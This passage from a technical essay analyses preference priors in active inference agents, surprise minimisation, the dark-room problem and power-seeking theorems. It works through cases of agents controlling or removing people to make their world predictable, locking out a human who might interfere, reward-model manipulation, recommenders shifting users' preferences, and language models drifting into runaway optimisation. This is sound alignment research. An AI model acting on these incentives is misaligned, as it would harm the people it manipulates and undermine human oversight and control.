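Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on a grid, ten of each kind, for 200 episodes of five steps. All the agents had the same corner as their goal, so the experiment isolates the effect of how a designer writes P*.

Agents with a soft prior for each step took longer to learn than those with a hard one, and some of them still missed the goal in several episodes after the 17th. Agents with a single P* improved at first, did much worse around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of them reaching the goal in most later episodes. Whether the prior was soft or hard made little difference for these agents. Those with a soft prior were at the goal 15% of the time and those with a hard prior 14.2%. The maximum possible was 20%, because reaching the corner takes four moves.

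The agents with a P* for each step settled on one route and learned less about how the grid worked. The agents with a single P* eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a path, but didn't test this.

These results support the comparison between choosing P* and designing a reward. They aren't evidence of Goodhart failure, because P* favoured the corner the researchers wanted the agents to reach, so the proxy matched the goal.

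### Other agents who know the target

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a measure for their own ends from people who respond to an incentive that the measure creates. Their example of the second is the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An agent that pays a contractor for a green light invites the same response, whether it wants the light to be green always or nine times in ten.

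A chatbot could also manipulate its own reward model. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones.

A soft target makes crude fraud easier to spot. If the agent believes that the heater works nine times in ten, the probability of a hundred green checks in a row is only about 0.00003, so that record should make it suspicious. But a contractor who knows the target can fake ninety green checks and ten red ones, scattered at random. The risk term is then zero, and only the information terms give the agent a reason to inspect the wiring. If the agent thinks fraud and honesty are equally likely, a conclusive inspection is expected to yield 0.69 nats of information. Once it is 99% sure that the contractor is honest, that falls to 0.056 nats, so a contractor with a long honest record can start cheating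 with little chance of being checked.

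## Does the agent gain by making the world predictable?

An agent that avoids surprise may have a reason to arrange its surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens, or to avoid inspecting a contractor's wiring, which an agent that values information has a reason to inspect. The strength of this incentive depends on the objective. An agent that only minimises surprise has the full incentive. An agent that minimises G with preferences over states has it wherever its observations are noisy. If the preferences are over observations, the incentive depends on which observations P* favours.

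### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle ask why an agent that acts to minimise surprise doesn't find an empty, silent, dark room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that surprise depends on how the agent interprets its sensations. Players who run around the edge of the pitch are surprising at a football match but not at an athletics meeting. For Thornton, this creates a dilemma. If the principle allows agents any interpretation at all, it is true by definition. If agents have no interpretation and only count how often each sensation occurs, they should block out their senses or move to the nearest dark room.

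Friston answers that surprise is relative to a model. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of ten other scenes a probability of 0.099. In the dark room the agent's sensations never vary, but each has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Outside, where the ten scenes appear at random, each has a surprise of only 2.3 nats, so the agent leaves. A cave animal stays because its model gives darkness a high probability. Friston accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist.

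The answer works only if the agent's expectation of lively scenes stays fixed. Suppose the agent's model is a running count that starts with the equivalent of 100 past observations, and the agent adds whatever it sees. After nine observations in the dark, darkness has a count of 10 and each lively scene still has 9.9, so leaving would now be more surprising than staying. An agent that foresaw this could accept nine surprising observations to get a long run of unsurprising ones. In an artificial agent, P* keeps the expectation fixed.

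Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), concede that Friston's answer gets the agent out of the room, but think it explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger there, they dance because they predict they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. They also reject the idea that hunger would drive the agent out. Following Klein, they point out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the agent dies.

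In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply that an agent has to minimise surprise over the long run, so it leaves the room to learn about the world, accepting more surprise now in exchange for less later. The information gain term in G represents this motive. Seth and colleagues write that the information terms arise naturally from the formalism, but Millidge also co-wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which concludes that G contains the drive to explore by construction. The reply therefore explains why an agent built to minimise G would leave the room, but not why an agent that minimises surprise would. Even for the first agent, the information terms fade as it learns, and after that only P* can keep it out of the room.

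In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone complain that nobody has specified whether the long run is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They add that people reread favourite poems, and that a terminally ill patient may take one last trip, although neither does much to improve future predictions. The complaint about the long run matters less for machines, because the designer chooses the planning horizon.

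Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue instead, in *Controlled Optimism*, that some predictions are optimistic and have high precision, so evidence does little to change them. The body goes on predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so the person looks for food. Precision can also change. A hunger striker's convictions may temporarily outweigh the body's predictions, and a child who sees herself as a maths whiz may revise that view after poor results, which turns a goal into an ordinary belief.

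Sun and Firestone respond with the "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They doubt that anyone would stay. Explaining this by saying that people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes makes "optimistic" just mean "desired", and the theory was supposed to do without desires. This is a serious objection to a theory of the mind. It matters less to an engineer, who has to write P* in any case, but the agent's behavior still depends heavily on what P* covers. An agent whose P* covers only its temperature and power supply would have some reason to build a Homeostatic Room and no reason to leave it.

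Sun and Firestone also raise the problem of pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, this person would drink more instead. A standard active inference agent can predict a bad outcome and act to prevent it, because its forecasts are separate from its P*. An agent that uses a single model for both acts to bring about a stock-market crash if it comes to expect one.

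### Two rooms

Agents that minimise G with preferences over states still have some incentive, though a weaker one, to seek the dark room, because this version of G penalises ambiguity. Suppose an agent must settle in one of two rooms, and P* gives room A a probability of 0.4 and room B 0.6. The agent's sensor has two possible readings. In room A, one of them appears 99% of the time, and in room B they are equally likely.

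| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 0.916 | 0.056 | 0.972 |
| Settle in B | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Make B as quiet as A, then settle there | 0.511 | 0.056 | 0.567 |

The agent avoids B, the room it prefers, because the penalty for B's noise outweighs the benefit of its better fit with P*. If the agent can make B as quiet as A, it reduces its total penalty by 0.405 nats per step compared with settling in A, or about 40 nats over 100 steps. An outcome with a probability of one in a million under P* adds a penalty of 13.8 nats, so the agent would accept such an outcome once to quieten B for 100 steps.

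The agent still gains from quietening B if it can choose rooms at random or if P* favours B more strongly. An agent that can randomise does best by choosing A 56% of the time, which gives a G of 0.39. It still chooses B less often than P* specifies, and quietening B would lower its G to 0.06. If P* gave B a probability of 0.999, the agent would settle in B despite the noise, but it would still gain 0.637 nats per step by quietening the room.

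Now suppose that the noise comes from a person in room B who opens and closes the window on impulse. The ambiguity term measures only how variable the readings are, so the person counts the same as a faulty sensor. The agent could lock the window, talk the person into a fixed routine or remove the person from the room. If P* covers only which room the agent is in, each of these plans lowers G to 0.567, whether or not the person objects.

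The agent might also learn to predict the person. Suppose the person opens the window when the sun is out, and the agent adds sunshine to the states in its model. Given the weather, the readings may then be 99% predictable, and the ambiguity falls to 0.056 without any change in the person's behaviour. If P* has no preference about the weather, the agent gains as much from understanding the person as from controlling them. Its choice then depends on other factors, which may favour control. Locking the window works whoever the person is, but understanding them helps only to the extent that their behaviour depends on things the agent can discover.

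A designer could try to protect the person by treating the window's position as a state and assigning "open" and "closed" a probability of 0.5 each in P*. A person who keeps the window open half the time then matches P* exactly, and locking the window adds 0.69 nats of risk. But P* now specifies how often the person should have the window open, so, as with the shutdown button, the agent has a reason to interfere if the person's wishes change.

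### Preferences over observations

When P* is defined over observations, G contains no separate penalty for noise. If the agent learns nothing from the readings, the entropy in the risk term cancels the ambiguity, as with the two gauges earlier.

Suppose P* gives each of the two readings a probability of 0.5. Room A then has a risk of 0.637 and an ambiguity of 0.056, while room B has a risk of 0 and an ambiguity of 0.693. The total for each room is 0.693, so the agent has no reason to prefer the quiet room or to make the noisy one quieter.

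The result changes if P* favours one reading. Suppose P* gives a probability of 0.9 to the reading that means the window is closed. With information gain at zero, G falls from 1.204 if the person closes the window half the time to 0.127 if they close it 99% of the time and 0.105 if they always close it. A person who always leaves it open is just as predictable, but G is then 2.303. The agent therefore gains by making the person compliant, and predictability is a side effect. A soft prior doesn't moderate this incentive, because the person's unpredictability does not itself lower G.

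The information terms work differently, because they reward the agent for what it learns about the world. Suppose the agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that one is fair, and it considers every possible bias of the other equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of each. It learns nothing from tossing the fair coin. The first toss of the unknown coin is worth 0.19 nats, but after 100 tosses the next one is worth only about 0.005. An agent rewarded for surprise itself would get 0.69 nats from every toss of the fair coin.

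Researchers call this last failure the "noisy TV" problem. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes how an agent that seeks surprise learns to keep watching a screen that shows nothing useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a case where an agent can either make an inspection or keep a display of random labels running. If rewarded for surprise, the agent keeps the display running, even though it already knows how random the labels are. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same effect over a long enough period.

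An agent that seeks information would therefore watch a new person closely, and might experiment on them, for as long as it had something to learn. It would gain nothing from the remaining randomness. While it was still learning, it would also have a small reason not to make the person simpler, because it could learn less from someone with a fixed routine. This holds for exact information gain. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* notes significant difficulties in implementing it, so in practice agents use approximations, which may reward noise.

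### Experiments with agents that only minimise surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) trains agents with no P* and no task reward. At each step, the agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log probability of the next state under that model. The policy also receives the model's parameters as input, so the agent can learn to accept surprise now if doing so makes later states more familiar.

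The researchers deliberately chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing.

| Environment | Source of disorder | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Falling blocks fill the board | To clear rows, with no deaths after 3,000 rounds of training |
| Doom (TakeCover) | Enemies appear and throw fireballs | To dodge the fireballs |
| Cliff | A simulated humanoid slides towards an edge | To brace against the ground and stop at the edge |
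| Treadmill | The floor moves backwards at 1 metre per second | To jump forward |
| Pedestal | Random forces and thrown objects | To stay on top |

In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent did as well as one trained directly to avoid losing. Agents that sought novelty did badly in these environments. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks, and the novelty-seeking humanoid jumped off the cliff. Surprise-minimising agents also learned to shoot enemies in Doom, though nobody had rewarded them for this or labelled the enemies as bad.

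The results depend on the environment. In Tetris, the entropy of the states the agent visited was 11.9 lower than under random play. In the Atari game Berzerk it was only 2.9 lower, and in River Raid it was 5.8 higher. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because a random player already sees little variety in them. The method also explores poorly on its own. In a haunted-house maze with a safe room at the far end, the agent found the room only when it was also rewarded for visiting new places.

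One of their experiments brings the method closer to active inference. They initialized the Tetris agent's model with pictures of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged the blocks to match. The pictures acted as a temporary P*, since each new observation reduced their weight in the model.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the dark-room problem. Their surprise-minimising agent stood still in a maze where nothing moved, and it scored zero on the Atari game Freeway. But in a field of randomly moving butterflies, it caught them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves. An agent that maximised surprise explored the maze and left the butterflies alone. These were small simulations, but the surprise-minimising agent removed independent creatures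 from its world because they were hard to predict, which is a direct example of the incentive in room B.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It learns to favour whichever choice moves the entropy further from what a random player would experience. This agent solved the maze and caught more than half of the butterflies in the larger field. The signal that guides its choice measures how much the agent can change its environment. Because this signal rewards control whether the agent raises or lowers entropy, it is closer to empowerment than to free energy.

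An agent that can't see everything can also avoid the unpredictable parts of the world. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared three objectives in a world with an empty room and a busy room containing two moving particles. The agent could stop a particle that was in view.

- An agent that minimised the surprise of its observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
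- An agent that sought information about the hidden state found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them.
- An agent that minimised the entropy of the hidden states it believed the world passed through found the particles and stopped them.

The second and third agents both had models that included particles out of sight, so neither could make a particle's position less uncertain by hiding from it. The second agent's objective only required it to know where the particles were at each moment, so watching them was enough. The third agent's objective gave it a worse score the more the particles moved, because movement spread its beliefs over more states, so it had to stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues designed the third objective to produce this behavior, and illustrate it with an agent that finds a goat and then builds a fence around it. They note that an agent that only reduces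 uncertainty would not resist changes it could predict, whereas their agent tries to prevent change altogether.

Berseth and colleagues suggested that penalising surprise might reduce the harm from a badly written reward by discouraging unusual behaviour. There is little evidence for this so far. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) added a surprise penalty to agents in a world with a predator, but this did not make them as cautious as mice, as intended. The paper attributes this to the penalty treating all surprises alike, whether the agent is safe or in danger.

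Transactive control uses prices to influence how much electricity people consume. In a simulation in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), an agent with a small surprise penalty (a weight of about 0.12) made energy use more consistent than the same agent without the penalty. Steady demand is useful to a power grid, but in a real building the agent would achieve it by making the occupants' behaviour more regular.

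### Surroundings that come to fit the model

An agent can also change its surroundings without planning to. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their environments, as beavers do by building dams. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a 2018 paper by Bruineberg and others, simulated this with an active inference agent that learns a route to a fixed location. In some runs, the ground changed wherever the agent walked, much as people wear a path into a lawn. The agent's model did not include this effect. As the agent learned about the ground, the ground changed to match the agent's habits, and the state they settled into depended on which changed more slowly.

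Suppose an agent expects people to accept its suggestions 90% of the time, but they actually accept them 50% of the time. After each interaction, the agent's expectation moves slightly towards the people's behaviour, and their behaviour moves slightly towards the agent's expectation. If both adjust at the same speed, they converge at 70%. If the people adjust ten times as fast as the agent, they converge at 86%, and if the agent adjusts ten times as fast, they converge at 54%. The agent's predictions end up equally accurate in all three cases, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the agent or the people adapted more.

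*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also distinguishes agents with preferences from agents without them. Without preferences, free energy is lowest wherever the agent's model fits its environment, so any of the three meeting points would minimize it. With preferences, the environment must also produce observations that are likely under P*. Adding P* therefore gives a designer some control over the result, but it also gives the agent an incentive to push the environment toward those observations.

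### Systems trained only to predict

A system can influence what it predicts even if it has no P* and its only action is to publish forecasts. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine built to predict everything. Demski connects the story to oracle AI (systems that only answer questions) and to inner optimisers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own). This route to influence is separate from active inference because it depends on how people train and select the system rather than on risk or ambiguity.

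Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors read the forecast. If it forecasts a 10% chance of failure, the depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it forecasts a 99% chance, they panic and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average surprise is 0.325 nats for the 10% forecast and 0.056 nats for the 99% forecast. A system that took the effects of its forecasts into account when minimizing average surprise would therefore choose the 99% forecast.

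Ordinary training doesn't make the system do this. It adjusts each forecast towards what happened, as if the forecast had played no part in causing it. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both right on average, so training leaves either one alone, and the system settles on whichever it starts near. It might cause a panic by accident, but it has no tendency to move from the calm forecast to the alarming one just because the alarming one would score better.

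Selection between systems can create a tendency to make the world predictable. If engineers run several copies at different banks and keep the copy with the lowest error, they will keep the one that caused a panic. Training could have the same effect if it produced an inner optimiser, a system that treats low error as a goal and plans to achieve it.

David Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. In one test, a learner meant to maximize only its immediate reward could give up some of that reward to improve its situation at the next step. Some learners began to do so when the researchers added an outer training process that copied the more successful ones. In a simulated recommendation task, strong versions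 of this outer process improved performance by changing the users. In the simple tests, the effect disappeared when the researchers regularly moved learners between environments so that none benefited from its own changes.

### Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that something like this already happens on social media. An algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what a user likes, but it can also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes.

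Suppose a user wants sports on half of their visits and politics on the other half, and the recommender can't tell which they want on a given visit. If it shows one item per visit, it gets a click on 50% of visits, which rises to 90% if the user comes to want politics 90% of the time. But predictability alone doesn't increase clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell's claim therefore requires that the recommender can make users both easier to predict and more willing to click. It also requires that the system plans for later visits, or that engineers select systems by their long-run results. A recommender that only picks the item most likely to get a click now has no incentive to change its users, though it may still change them.

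The best support comes from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement. The recommenders learned to shift the preferences of simulated users. Recommenders penalised for unwanted shifts avoided causing them and still generated engagement. The experiment shows that the incentive can work as Russell describes if users respond as they do in the simulation.

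Evidence from real users gives less support to the part of the claim about extremism. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content from like-minded sources about 23,000 Facebook users saw, by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. The change had no measurable effect on the users' political polarisation. However, three months is short compared with years of use, the study changed only one feature of the feed, and it measured political attitudes rather than how predictable the users' clicks were. A direct test would randomly assign people to recommenders with short or long planning horizons, then use a separate model, which had no part in choosing what they saw, to predict their choices.

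## Does a goal that can be fully met remove the reason to gain power?

More clicks always improve a recommender's score, so it has a reason to change its users in ways that make them click more. By the homeostasis argument, an agent with a target it can hit seems to have no similar reason to gain power. Once the greenhouse is as warm as P* requires, the agent gains nothing from a second stove, or from money, land or control over the grower.

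Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI can still have reason to gain power when its goal can be fully met. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain it has succeeded, because a sensible agent is never completely certain of anything. It may have miscounted, so it can always raise the probability of success a little by counting again, and then by building better instruments and more computers to check the count. If nothing in its goal penalizes the use of those resources, even a tiny gain is enough to justify it. Bostrom also considers an AI that settles for any plan with a 95% chance of success, and objects that it has no reason to choose a modest plan over an extravagant one.

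### What extra certainty is worth

Bostrom's AI wants success to be as probable as possible. An agent with a preference prior may not.

In a fully observed world, an agent with a soft target of 0.9 gains nothing from being more than 90% certain of reaching its goal, as it showed by preferring an 80% plan to a 99% one. Part of Bostrom's argument applies again under a hard target of 0.999, because the agent gains 0.014 nats by going from 99% to 99.9%. It gains nothing by going on to 99.99%.

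The argument holds in full when G reduces to expected utility, which happens when the preferences concern observations and the agent learns nothing from the readings. If P* gives the preferred reading a probability of 0.9, cutting misreadings from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.020 nats, the next tenfold cut gains 0.002, and the gains never reach zero. An agent that already knew it had a million paperclips would keep buying better counters just to see the right number displayed more often. Having a best possible score doesn't remove this incentive. Marklund and colleagues assume in their theorem on catastrophe that the proxy reward has a highest-ranked outcome, so their result covers goals that an agent could in principle achieve fully.

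The information terms give the agent a separate reason to recount. An error-free recount is worth 0.325 nats to an agent that is 90% sure of its count, and still worth 0.008 nats to one that is 99.9% sure.

A soft target doesn't give the agent a reason to stop acting either. Even when it sees a million paperclips, it could improve its score by changing the count on one step in ten, chosen at random, just as it would turn some green checks red.

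Bostrom's objection about extravagant plans applies to every version. A plan that buys one stove and a plan that seizes all the fuel in the county both score zero if each warms the greenhouse nine nights in ten, so the softmax gives them equal probability. Meeting the target removes a reason to gain power, but the agent has a reason to refrain only if P* also covers the fuel.

### How the value of power runs out

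An agent that can't yet meet its target has a strong reason to gain power. If it can keep the greenhouse warm only half the time, a target of 0.9 gives it a penalty of 0.51 nats per step, or 51 over a hundred steps. To meet the target over those steps, it would accept any penalty below 51 nats elsewhere, which is enough to cover three outcomes that P* gives one chance in a million each.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can choose from. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent never loses by having a larger set, and neither does one that minimises KL divergence, because both can ignore the additions. But a larger set stops helping the KL minimiser once the set contains its target distribution, P*, whereas it can keep helping the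 utility maximiser until the set contains its best outcome with certainty, which no real agent can have.

The table shows how many nats an agent could still save over 100 steps by buying more equipment, when each unit halves the chance of failure. In the first two columns, failures happen in the world and the agent sees them clearly. In the last column, failures are misreadings that give the agent no information.

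| Units of equipment | Chance of failure | Risk, soft target (0.9) | Risk, hard target (0.999) | Expected utility, ln P* with P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51 | 276 | 110 |
| 2 | 25% | 9.2 | 117 | 55 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.32 | 49 | 27 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The soft-target agent stops gaining at four units and the hard-target agent at ten. Both reach zero by leaving some equipment idle part of the time. The agent in the last column never stops gaining, but after ten units any penalty above 0.21 nats would deter it from acquiring more. Bostrom's argument therefore requires either a very small penalty for acquiring resources or a very long horizon. Over a million steps, the gain remaining after ten units is 2,146 nats.

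### Spare capacity as insurance

Equipment that is useless today may be needed after an accident. Suppose the stove can keep the greenhouse as warm as the agent likes, but each day there is a 0.1% chance that a storm destroys it. If that happens, the greenhouse is warm only half the time from then on. How much would the agent give for a spare stove that is sure to work?

The answer depends on how the agent plans. Under sophisticated inference, which takes into account what the agent will know later, each night after a storm adds 0.51 nats with the soft target. Under the standard scheme, which plans fixed sequences of actions, only the overall chance of warmth on each night matters, so the agent can offset the chance of a broken stove by planning more warmth for the nights when the stove still works.

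| Planning horizon | Soft target, later knowledge counted | Soft target, fixed sequence | Hard target, later knowledge counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nights | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 100 nights | 2.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 nights | 188 | just under 60 | 1,017 |

If the agent accounts for what it will know later, the value of the spare at first grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer plan includes more chances of a storm and more nights after one. The fixed-sequence agent assigns no value to a spare until the chance of a broken stove passes 20%, which takes 223 nights. This makes it less inclined to acquire things but also badly prepared, because if a storm comes on the third night, it will incur a penalty of 0.51 nats every night afterwards, just like the other agent.

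An agent that doubts its own model has a reason to insure against storms even if the model contains none. Suppose it is 99% confident that storms never happen and gives a 1% probability to their happening with a daily chance of 1%. A spare stove is then worth 4.6 nats over 1,000 nights if the agent counts later knowledge. After 100 quiet nights, its doubt falls to 0.37%, and the spare is worth 1.7 nats over the next 1,000. Quiet nights therefore weaken the reason to insure, though they provide almost no evidence about a disaster that comes once a century.

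Bostrom's point about certainty applies here, even to soft targets. An agent that plans over a million one-minute steps (less than two years) and assigns a one-in-a-million chance to an early and permanent failure expects to lose 0.51 nats from that chance alone. With fixed sequences it would ignore the danger, because a soft target of 0.9 lets it disregard any doubt up to 20%, though a target of 0.999 lowers that limit to 0.2%.

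A spare stove is harmless insurance, but the arithmetic is the same if the danger is that the grower will sell the stove. Preventing the sale is worth 188 nats over 1,000 nights, whether the agent does it by asking, hiding the stove or locking the grower out. Limiting how much fuel an agent can use does not limit how much it gains from controlling whoever might interfere. A designer can shorten the horizon, which reduces the incentive most, or define P* over the agent's methods as well as the temperature.

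### Agents that seek options and agents that seek a target

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of agent that receive no external reward. The first tries to follow as many different future paths as possible. At each step it scores the entropy of its actions, plus in some versions the weighted entropy of the resulting states, and later steps count for less. The second maximises empowerment. The third minimises expected free energy, defined in the paper as the summed KL divergence between the states the agent predicts and a target distribution over states.

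The path-seeker has an incentive to stay alive even without a separate survival goal, because a dead agent has only one possible future. It also always benefits from having more options. With nine equally good actions it scores ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step, and each doubling of the number of actions adds another 0.69 nats. A soft-target agent has no comparable incentive to keep gaining options.

One test world was a grid of four rooms, each with a small food source in a corner. The agents lost a unit of energy per step and died when their energy reached zero.

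- The path-seeker stored enough energy to travel and reached all four rooms.
- The empowerment agent, looking five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, and the food.
- The free-energy agent, looking 200 steps ahead, also visited only part of the grid.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the free-energy agent's best policy is deterministic, so it varies its behaviour only when actions tie for best. This is compatible with the soft-target agent's preference for coin tosses if the objective scores each action separately, because it then rewards randomness in an action's results but not in the choice of action.

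They also prove that in a deterministic world with an endless but discounted future, the free-energy agent is equivalent to one that earns a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. When every action has a certain result, the entropy term is zero and the risk is just minus ln P*. The equivalence also requires a target that treats all living states alike and disfavours death. Such a target already builds survival into P*, so the result doesn't show that free energy leads to survival by itself.

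Agents rewarded only for staying alive kept a margin of safety and didn't expand, as the saturation argument predicts. When balancing a pole on a cart, such an agent kept the pole close to upright, as far as possible from failure. The free-energy agent also avoided large angles, while the path-seeker swung the pole from side to side. A four-legged robot rewarded only for staying alive spent long periods without going anywhere. But these agents had little chance to expand in their worlds. The energy store had a fixed maximum, and an agent could not make itself safer by building anything or taking control of others.

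The path-seekers also give some evidence about horizons. Versions that valued unpredictable results were drawn to a room that moved its occupants around at random. Those that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't count on reaching food. The objective is different, but a longer horizon again made a reliable food supply more valuable.

### Language models with bounded goals

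All of this concerns agents that actually minimise the objective their designers wrote. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to a bounded goal when the goal is only in their instructions and feedback. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step the model received the full history and replied with the amounts to consume.

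In the simplest task, the model had to keep one internal level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Each unit consumed raised the level and earned 1 point. When the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded. In a second task, they had to manage two independent levels, and both models sometimes drove one level far above its target.

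In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps, then let the second rise to 227 above its target of 100. In the worst run, its consumption per step rose from 10 units to 15, 20, 25 and so on, with brief pauses, until it reached 325. The second level ended 10,978 above target. By then, consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was nearly 110,000 points. The level could fall only through random changes, by about one unit per step on average, so returning to the target would have taken about 11,000 steps of consuming nothing.

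Another task had no upper targets. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two stockpiles, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, GPT-4o mini was given an explicit hint to keep the stockpiles balanced. It split the units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10, and was still choosing 0 and 10 at the end. Its total reward fell from about +5 on the first step to about −488 on the last. The hint improved performance overall but didn't prevent such failures.

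Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as drifting into the behaviour of a runaway optimiser. They suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to copy recent actions, a default towards maximising, and training that adds up different rewards linearly. The first best explains the number sequences, because a model continuing a pattern would go from 315 to 320 to 325, whereas a model trying to maximise its reward would have stopped when the reward collapsed. The behaviour is dangerous whatever the cause, but only a default towards maximising would show that these models have a hidden unbounded goal.

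It is also unclear how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no aggregate scores, and some runs stayed on track for all 100 steps. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide the patterns because the failures begin at different steps and affect different objectives. They add that a model usually doesn't recover once it goes wrong. The paper's February 2026 revision still covers only the same two models, both from 2024.

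Studies of goal drift in other tasks suggest that newer models drift less but still drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when it had to switch goals after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost completely after 64. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models generally resist drift better in a simulated stock-trading task. But when given a history in which the same model had pursued the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. More explicit instructions helped some models.

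An agent that recalculated its KL divergence at every step would not drift by copying its own history, because if the level were thousands of units above target, each further unit would worsen the agent's score. Wen's design, in which a language model rates the plans, lacks this protection.

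## Do the power-seeking theorems hold for preference priors?

Each calculation so far has taken one goal, such as a greenhouse that is warm nine nights in ten, and worked out what an agent with that goal would do. The power-seeking theorems take one situation and count how many goals favour seeking power in it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many situations most reward functions favour staying alive and keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended this result to many agents that don't maximise reward. The extended result also covers agents that minimise the risk term in G, but it can fail when the score includes ambiguity or information gain.

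### Counting goals in Pac-Man

Both papers use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Suppose a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The agent that controls him can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
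| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six versions favour staying alive. Any three different utilities would give the same count, because there is one way to die and two ways to live. If a version ranks death first, swapping death's utility with that of either the apple or the cherry produces a version that favours life. The two versions that favour death therefore yield four different versions that favour life. Turner and colleagues use the term "orbit" for the set of all versions of a goal that can be made by permuting its utilities among the outcomes.

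The 2021 paper concerns agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward at each step, with later rewards counting for less. It defines the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [ V*(s) − R(s) ].

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent must move to one of two such states has a power of 2/3, and with three it has 3/4.

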